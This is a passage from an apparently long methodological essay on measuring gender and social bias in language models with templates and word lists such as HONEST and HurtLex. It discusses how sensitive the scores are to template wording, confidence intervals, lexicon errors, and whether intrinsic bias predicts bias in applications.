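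GEST also needs neither lexicon coverage nor a choice of K, because it compares two given words. It can therefore test a model whose top completions are mostly unusable. GEST measures grammatical gender, which complicates the lexicon tests. However, it covers only women and men and only the chosen stereotypes, so a model could produce slurs about women and still score 1.

The GEST results add to the doubts about the West Slavic study's finding of no bias in valence, arousal and dominance. They don't directly contradict it, because that study used three single-language models and GEST used multilingual ones. Running GEST on the same three models would be a fairer comparison. *EuroGEST* also found the stereotypes in all 24 generative models it tested, so they are not limited to older masked models. Larger models generally had stronger stereotypes.

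### Rewording a template

A measure of bias should not depend much on whether a template uses "is" or "was". In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested for this dependence by rewording templates from earlier studies while keeping roughly the same meaning. A small group of language researchers reviewed the new versions.

For masked models, the original template was "[person] is [trait]". The test measures how much a trait changes the probability of a male or female word in the first position. For the word "he", this is

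log [ P("he" when the trait is visible) / P("he" when the trait is hidden) ].

Subtracting the same quantity for "she" gives the bias score, which is positive if the trait favours "he". Dividing by the probability with the trait hidden removes the model's general preference for one pronoun. Seshadri and colleagues counted the traits with a positive score in RoBERTa.

| Template | Positive traits linked to men | Negative traits linked to men |
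|---|---|---|
| is (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| was | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| can be described as | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

RoBERTa links most traits to women when the sentence uses "is" and to men when it uses "was", so a researcher who tested only one of these sentences could reach either conclusion. The average for negative traits rises by 162%, but the spread between individual templates is more informative than the average.

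Some of the change may be legitimate. One rewording, "is prone to being", suits bad traits better than good ones, and the past tense suggests a story about someone who may have died. This is also an extreme case, because the original test had only one template. With 15 templates, as in HONEST, the effects of individual wordings should partly cancel out. The experiment measures probabilities, not lexicon matches, so it doesn't show how much HONEST scores would change. It would take little work to find out by writing several versions of each template, running the same models and counting the matches again.

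### Changing K

The measure in the rewording experiment doesn't use K, but lexicon scores depend on it. As in the original HONEST experiments, changing K can change which of two models scores higher. NorBERT2 has a higher HONEST score than NorBERT at K = 1 (3.56% against 3.10%) but a lower one at K = 5 (2.29% against 3.78%), and it also scores lower at K = 10 and 20. The difference at K = 1 is only three hurtful words (23 against 20).

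Raising K, the number of top completions scored, does not affect the score the same way in every model. Four of the nine Scandinavian models have their highest score at K = 1. SwedishBERT peaks at K = 5, while SwedishBERT2 rises from zero at K = 1 to 0.51% at K = 20. Reporting scores at several values of K shows whether a study's conclusion depends on the choice. Agreement among these scores is not independent confirmation, because the top 20 completions include the top five.

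### Rewording tests from 2026

Recent tests on generative models suggest that averages over many items are much steadier than results for single items. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten models on 362 English items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. He reworded the items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model rewrite 100 of them.

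The average score typically moved by only about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the 30 combinations of model and machine rewording showed a reliable shift. But the scores of individual items before and after rewording had a correlation of 0.48. Kumar uses the movement under rewording as a noise floor, so a gap between two languages that does not exceed it is weak evidence of a difference in bias. Lexicon studies could compare the gap between women and men with the same kind of noise floor.

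In *BiAxisBias* (2026), eight models answered the same questions in five equivalent wordings. The model's choice changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of these changes occur even without rewording, since 6.3% of choices changed when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times, compared with 10.5% when they used three wordings. Each model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, but the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

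The ranking of models is less reliable when their scores are close. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) compared three prompt wordings in English and Bangla. Every bias score stayed positive, but GPT-4.1-mini's English score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, though a change in the software that ran the model may have contributed. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers and found that a new template changed 13% to 23% of individual stereotype decisions.

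Rewording can also change how often a model gives a usable answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate the people of different places. GPT-6 Luna refused 10% of the questions about intelligence with the original prompt and 61% with the rating scale reversed. Masked models can't refuse, but a new wording could make them return more fragments or words missing from the lexicon, so any rewording test should also measure coverage.

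None of these studies scored completions with a lexicon, but they suggest that a large gap in one direction, averaged over hundreds of varied items, will usually remain after rewording, while small gaps and close rankings often change.

### Why completions are not independent

A template test can produce thousands of completions, but most of them are variations on a few sentences. NorBERT's 12,900 completions at K = 20 come from about 15 templates, each filled with 43 identity terms. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity term, and the 20 completions of each sentence all fit the same context. If one template tends to elicit insults, it affects hundreds of completions.

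The uncertainty in the score comes from the choice of templates. Rerunning the model doesn't measure it, because the completions are the same every time. A useful interval should show how far the score might have moved if the researchers had written 15 other templates of the same kind.

The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how much the dependence matters:

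D = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of completions per template and ρ is the correlation between completions from the same template. Dividing the number of completions by D gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Each of NorBERT's templates has 43 × 20 = 860 completions. Even if ρ were only 0.02, D would be about 18, and the 12,900 completions would be worth about 710 independent ones. The 95% interval around the score of 2.58% would widen from 2.3–2.9% to about 1.4–3.7%.

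Other language model tests also understate their error when they treat related items as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled when he accounted for the correlation between questions about the same passage. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), where each group had six comparisons, the intervals widened by only 11% to 27%. Template tests have few groups and hundreds of completions in each, so they could need a much larger correction.

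### Calculating an interval from whole templates

The usual solution is to resample whole templates, a version of the statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. For each template, calculate the share of hurtful completions for women and for men, and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw as many templates as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
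3. Average the gaps of the drawn templates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Keeping women and men together in each template matters because a template that tends to produce insults about everybody then has little effect on the gap. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups automatically. The same procedure works for average valence or dominance.

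Suppose a test has six templates, each with 300 completions for women and 300 for men. Overall, 6% of the completions for women and 4% of those for men are hurtful. The gaps for the individual templates (women minus men) are 6, 1, 0, 5, −2 and 2 percentage points, an average of 2.

| Method | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Treat every completion as independent | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Resample whole templates | about −0.2 to 4.2 |
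| *t* interval from the six gaps | −1.2 to 5.2 |

Only the first of the three methods makes the gap look clearly larger than zero. The *t* interval is the average plus or minus 2.57 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the six gaps (3.03) divided by √6, or 1.24. The factor is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because six values give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The bootstrap does not correct for a small number of templates, so its interval is too narrow when there are few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) confirmed in simulations that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should in small samples. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was accurate at every sample size they tried. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the minimum for standard corrections, and HONEST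 has only 15 templates. With so few, the *t* interval is simple and more cautious than the bootstrap, although it assumes that the gaps are roughly normally distributed.

To narrow the interval, researchers need to write more templates, preferably with different predicates and not just new wordings of the old ones. Adding identity terms or raising K will not help much, because both add completions to the same templates.

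## From a word score to a claim about harm

Martinková and colleagues describe up to 13.2% of the completions in their study as harmful to gender groups. What they had counted was words that appear in HurtLex. Getting from such a match to harm takes five steps:

1. The word is in the lexicon, and the entry belongs there.
2. The word has its hurtful sense in this sentence.
3. The sentence is hurtful to the group it mentions.
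4. The model treats this group differently from other groups.
5. People come to harm when someone uses the model.

The HONEST score shows only that completions contain words from the lexicon. Separate scores for each group add some evidence that the model treats the groups differently. Researchers usually assume the other steps needed to support a claim about harm, and each of those assumptions can be wrong.

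### Hurtful words in harmless sentences

A lexicon entry can be a mistake. The English list in Hugging Face's program seems to contain "politician", so "The man works as a politician" would count as hurtful. Researchers can fix such errors by reading the most frequent matches and deleting the harmless ones. They should do this before comparing the groups, because someone who already knows the result could choose the deletions that improve it.

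"Gay" is a harder case, because people use it both as an insult and as a plain description. In "My son is gay" it is probably descriptive, and Nozza and colleagues accept that such a sentence is not necessarily hurtful. In conversation, people would also consider who is speaking. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on tweets with features of African-American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call these tweets offensive if researchers had first told them about possible dialect differences. A model's completion has no speaker or audience, so a rater has to imagine both.

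Even a word in its hurtful sense can appear in a harmless sentence. One of the West Slavic templates is "Non-binary people do not like ___". If a model filled the blank with "criminals", HurtLex might produce a match, although the sentence does not insult non-binary people. If the model filled it with "children", the sentence would be a hostile generalisation, but a valence test would score the word as pleasant. Researchers should score negated templates separately or leave them out.

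These errors compound. Suppose 90% of the matched entries belong in the lexicon, 80% of those are used in their hurtful sense, and 90% of those appear in a sentence that is hurtful to the group. About 65% of the matches (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65) would meet all three conditions.

### Differences that may not be bias

"My son is a murderer" is a claim about one person. It becomes evidence of a stereotype about men only if the model completes many sentences about men this way, and fewer about women. Even then, the difference may partly reflect who commits murder, since most murderers are men and the model learned from texts about them.

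Whether a model's associations count as bias depends on how a good model should behave. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier test that uses the sentence "People who came from ___ are pirates". The test treats a model as biased if it prefers particular countries, such as Somalia over Austria, so to pass, a model would have to ignore that Austria has no coast. Occupations raise the same question. One developer may want a model's associations to match real employment figures without exaggerating them, while another may want no association at all.

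A model can pass under one standard of bias and fail under another. Suppose nine out of ten murderers in a country are men, and a model returns "murderer" nine times as often for sons as for daughters. The model matches the statistics, but it would fail any test that requires equal treatment. A lexicon score can't show which standard is right, so researchers need to choose one and justify their choice.

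A model that treats two groups equally may still harm one more than the other. Goldfarb-Tarrant's team points out that people tend to remember what confirms their beliefs, so the same negative text can do more damage to a group that already faces a stereotype. A model that called migrants and non-migrants thieves equally often would show no gap between the groups, but its completions could still hurt migrants more.

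### Polite words that demean

Both kinds of lexicon have trouble with benevolent sexism, which seems positive but is still sexist. Stańczak and Augenstein contrast it with hostile sexism, which is openly negative, and cite research in which benevolent sexism affected women's cognitive performance more strongly. In their example, if a model links women to "attractive" so strongly that it links them less to "professional", the compliment can contribute to discrimination.

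Nozza and colleagues print some completions of this kind, including "The woman likes to cry" and a Spanish sentence that describes a woman as the most attractive. Neither contains an insult, so a list of hurtful words should miss both. Nozza and colleagues left benevolent sexism, such as the idea that women are good at cooking and men at ruling, for future work.

A valence score can count a stereotype as favourable treatment if its words are pleasant. Sentiment scores have the same weakness, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 23 of the 90 bias tests they reviewed compare sentiment. They add that many stereotypes, such as those about a group's food or clothing, are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Valence ratings cannot detect these stereotypes.

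Dominance ratings should help, because many polite stereotypes about women involve weakness or dependence. But a low score may mean only that a word is gentle.

The dominance rating applies to the completion, not to the person in the sentence. Suppose a model completes "The woman takes care of the ___" with "baby" and "The man takes care of the ___" with "boss". "Baby" probably has a lower dominance rating than "boss", even though the woman is in charge of the baby. Dominance scores are easier to interpret in templates such as "The woman is a ___", where the completion describes the subject.

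Stańczak and Augenstein also list several kinds of representational harm, and the two lexica cover only some of them:

| Kind of harm | Hurtful-word list | Affect ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Denigration: derogatory terms for a group | Detects the terms it lists | Show that a word is unpleasant, but not that it is a slur |
| Stereotyping: common, often negative depictions | Detects stereotypes expressed as insults | Detect some stereotypes about pleasantness, activity or power |
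| Under-representation: a group appears too rarely | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Ex-nomination: one group is the unnamed norm, as in "politician" and "female politician" | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |

This method cannot detect under-representation because the researchers decide how many sentences mention each group. A study could detect it by leaving the subject blank and counting how often the model fills in each group.

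### When HONEST underestimates hurtful language

Nozza and colleagues call their results "the tip of the iceberg" based only on the feminine forms missing from HurtLex. Removing harmless matches would lower the score, so the missing words alone don't show that the score is too low.

Let *H* be the true number of hurtful completions, *m* the number that the list misses and *f* the number of false matches. The number of matches is then

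*M* = *H* − *m* + *f*.

The score is an underestimate only if *f* is smaller than *m*, meaning that false matches are rarer than missed insults. The same condition follows from two common measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of matches that are truly hurtful, and recall is the share of hurtful completions that the list finds. The number of correct matches equals both precision × *M* and recall × *H*, so

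*M* / *H* = recall / precision.

If precision is 65%, as in the example above, the score is too low only when the list finds less than 65% of the hurtful completions.

Both outcomes are possible in practice. By this formula, the English word list in the MuTox study flagged about 0.78 speech recordings for every toxic one, so its total was too low. The Finnish list flagged about five for every toxic one, so its total was far too high. These were not HurtLex lists, and a template about a person probably produces fewer false matches than everyday speech. Still, a translated list with many harmless entries could easily produce too high a score.

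Researchers could check the word list's count by reading a sample of completions. BERT-base has 298 matches among its 8,400 completions at K = 20, few enough to read in full. Suppose 119 of these are harmless, and 10 of 500 randomly chosen unmatched completions are hurtful. At that 2% rate, the list would miss about 162 of the 8,102 unmatched completions. The corrected total would be 298 − 119 + 162 = 341, or 4.1% of all completions instead of 3.55%.

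Even this check may not show whether the score is too high or too low. With 10 cases in 500, the true rate of missed insults could be from about 1% to 3.6%, which puts the corrected total between roughly 260 and 470. That range includes the original 298, so the researchers would have to read more unmatched completions to find out.

A score that underestimates the total can also get the difference between groups wrong. This invented example has 1,000 completions for each gender:

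| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hurtful completions | 60 | 50 |
| Missed by the list | 30 | 10 |
| False matches | 5 | 15 |
| Matches | 35 | 55 |

The list produces 90 matches when there are 110 hurtful completions, so the overall score is too low. But by its count men receive more hurtful words, when women actually do. Knowing that the total is an underestimate is therefore not enough to trust the measured gap between men and women.

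Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue instead that current tests underestimate the extent of harm because they capture too few kinds of bias. For example, tests that name a group directly can't measure bias against people who speak a marginalised dialect. This claim is better supported, but it concerns harms that the tests don't cover, so it doesn't imply that a particular HONEST percentage is too low.

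### Unclear aims in bias research

Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. The papers' methods often did not fit their stated aims. Thirty papers gave allocational harm, such as unfair access to jobs or credit, as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

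About 16% of the papers mentioned an immediate representational harm together with a more distant allocational one. Nozza and colleagues' paper, published a year later, has a similar gap. Its introduction mentions recruiting tools and equal opportunities, but its experiment counts hurtful words. The experiment can still be worthwhile because, as Blodgett's team argues, representational harms matter in their own right. Language helps maintain social hierarchies, so a demeaning portrayal can be harmful even if nobody loses a job because of it. The team recommends that researchers state their value judgments openly and work with the communities the technology affects.

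In a 2021 follow-up, Blodgett and others examined StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of stereotyped sentences that are common alternatives to lexicon tests. They found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and errors in StereoSet and data problems in CrowS-Pairs, according to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021). Switching to these collections would therefore not avoid the question of what a score means.

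Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that little had improved by 2023. Of the 90 tests they examined, 11% did not make clear which bias they were studying, and 22% did not make clear how a good model would behave. For 71%, researchers gave no reason for their choice of identity terms.

HONEST does better than many of these tests on one point, because its aim is fairly clear: a model should not return hurtful words. However, Goldfarb-Tarrant's team notes that a fixed set of single-word outputs is a poor way to show that a model never produces toxic text. The full distribution of possible outputs would be more informative. Masked models make this easy, since a researcher can add up the probabilities of all listed words for a blank:

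P(hurtful) = Σ P(*w*), where the sum runs over the vocabulary entries *w* that are in the lexicon.

This measure does not require choosing K, and it gives a likely insult more weight than an unlikely one. It would still inherit all the errors in the word list.

The 2023 review distinguishes several kinds of validity, which is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to. Content validity means that a test covers the relevant parts of a concept, and benevolent sexism is a clear gap in that coverage. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other established measures. In the Scandinavian results, a classifier and HurtLex often differed on which gender fared worse, which is evidence against convergent validity.

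Other bias tests have the same problem. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports that the choice of prompts, measure and settings can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same model. Delobelle and colleagues compared supposedly meaningless sentence templates by using each to score gender bias in 20 random sets of professions. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores were slightly negatively correlated. The templates' scores agreed more when the team used the model's vector for the inserted word instead of its vector for the whole sentence.

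### Bias inside a model and in its applications

Predictive validity, a measure's ability to predict a related outcome, matters most for claims about harm. Nozza and colleagues write that pre-trained models "bring their biases along wherever they are used". If so, a high score should predict unfair results in an application built on the model. Researchers call bias in the model itself intrinsic and bias in an application extrinsic. Of the 90 tests in the 2023 review, 61 measured only models not yet adapted to an application.

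Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the link with WEAT, a measure of bias in word vectors. One version asks whether male words are closer than female words to career terms. For each word *w*, it calculates

*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, career words) − average cos(*w*, family words),

where cos is high for vectors that point in similar directions. The test then compares the values of *s* for male and female words.

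The team trained word vectors with word2vec and fastText. They made the vectors more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used each version in a program that detects hate speech or works out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference). They measured extrinsic bias as the gap between groups in the program's precision or recall, and compared it with WEAT in 32 combinations of application, training method and measures.

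| Application | Correlation between WEAT and bias in the application |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, not significant with fastText |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | None positive, one moderate negative result with fastText |
| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | None overall |

The overall result for English hate speech obscures a split in recall, where the correlation was positive when the team had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. The training method also made a large difference. Before any changes, the program's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

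WEAT and the applications may not have measured the same bias. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word sets from the application data, the correlations were moderate to high for coreference but still low or absent for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was 0, the coreference program had an F1 gap of about 0.1. An intrinsic test can therefore predict some differences between models, but it doesn't show that any of them is fair.

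Both studies used older word vectors that stay the same in every sentence, so they are only indirect evidence about masked models. Delobelle and colleagues tested five masked models, including BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each one to guess people's professions from their biographies and measured how much its success rate differed between women and men. One WEAT variant correlated strongly with this gap, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. They conclude that current intrinsic measures do not correlate with unfair allocations in applications.

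This experiment is too small to support a firm conclusion either way. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.44 for 20 models. Most of the correlations were also negative, which is puzzling. Delobelle and colleagues expected negative correlations because a higher score on the biography test means more bias. But a higher CrowS-Pairs score normally means more bias too, so a negative correlation would suggest that the models with more internal bias were fairer in the application.

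*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) provides stronger evidence that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not necessarily correlate. It compared the two across 19 models that, like BERT, adjust each word's vector to its sentence. The result held even after the study corrected for mismatched measures, noisy test data and differences in how the applications were set up.

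The choice of test sentences may explain some of the conflicting results. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers used the same dataset for both. With a different dataset for the intrinsic measure, the two shared only 2.5% of their variance (*r*² = 0.025). Template tests always use different data, because their sentences don't come from the application.

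The question is still open in 2026. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives a negative answer. Its literature review notes that an intrinsic score can change without changing an application's behaviour, and that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context. It also cites a survey in which methods that lowered bias scores sometimes changed how well the model predicted language, which makes a lower score harder to interpret.

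A weak link is plausible for masked models, because developers usually train them further on labelled examples before using them. Delobelle and colleagues point out that this further training can introduce its own biases. It may also change the associations that a template test measured.

None of this tests HONEST or affect ratings directly. Researchers could test them by adapting 20 or more masked models to the same task, such as detecting hate speech, and comparing each model's HONEST gap with its gap in errors. Until someone does, a high HONEST score is a reason to test an application for bias, but it isn't safe to skip the test because the score is low.

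The correlation studies also provide little evidence about representational harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that all the applications in their 2020 study were classifiers, where unfair errors are mainly allocational. If a writing tool suggested "whore" after "The woman is a", the user would see the insult directly, so showing harm would not require a link to another application. Completion tests suit writing tools well. Masked models are rarely used this way, so there is good reason to test the generative models that people do use for writing.

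### What word scores are good for

Despite these problems, lexicon scores have advantages. They take few resources to compute, and anyone can list the matches to see why a model got its score, which is much harder with a classifier. Lexica are also available in many languages, whereas 78 of the 90 tests in the 2023 review covered only English. The reviewers suspect that multilingual studies make less use of sentiment and regard (the attitude a text expresses towards a group) because there are too few classifiers for languages other than English.

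The results are also easy to reproduce if researchers name the model, the templates and the lexicon version. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) warns that many large models are accessible only through a company's interface, with no guarantee that they stay the same. A downloaded masked model doesn't have this problem. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that tests with a fixed number of output words are easier to repeat but capture less.

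Delobelle and colleagues offer some indirect support for completion tests. They recommend intrinsic measures that don't rely directly on vectors, and one of their two examples is DisCo, which compares a model's top three completions. But they also want researchers to test applications.

### Mohammad's advice applied to template studies

Mohammad's advice to users of the NRC VAD Lexicon would also improve HurtLex studies. He recommends comparing groups or periods, because a percentage alone is not very informative. He also advises researchers to draw conclusions from hundreds or thousands of words and never to judge a single sentence by the ratings of its words. Researchers who use only the lexicon should make claims about word use, not about the people who use the words.

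Many template studies follow the advice to compare groups. Nozza and colleagues break their results down by gender, and Martinková and colleagues compare four groups of subjects. Papers that report only a total HONEST score do not make such comparisons.

Thousands of completions often come from only 15 templates, so they may not satisfy the advice on sample size. Mohammad also reasons that words with several meanings matter little in a large sample. This is true if the errors they cause are about equally common in the groups being compared. If a model returns "gay" mostly for men, and HurtLex always counts it as hurtful, more completions will only make the wrong gap look more certain. Recalculating the gap without the most common ambiguous words would show how much of it depends on them.

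Template studies most often go too far in their claims about word use. SlovakBERT's results show that, in the translated sentences, 10.1% of the top 20 completions for men and 7.3% of those for women were in HurtLex, but not that these completions were harmful to gender groups. The conclusion that the three models show no bias in valence, arousal or dominance also goes too far. It would be more accurate to say that the shares of highly rated words differed by up to 1.2 percentage points between men and women, and that lexicon coverage is unknown.

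Mohammad warns that raters' prejudices can affect the scores of words for identity groups. Asking raters what most English speakers think only partly reduces this effect. If raters gave "homosexual" a low valence, a model that returned the word would seem to describe someone unpleasantly, even though the low score came from the raters. Researchers should check the ratings of any identity terms in the completions and report results with and without them.

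The advice against judging single sentences applies to word ratings, not to human readers, who can recognise a hostile completion that contains no listed word. Researchers should therefore publish their completions along with the scores.
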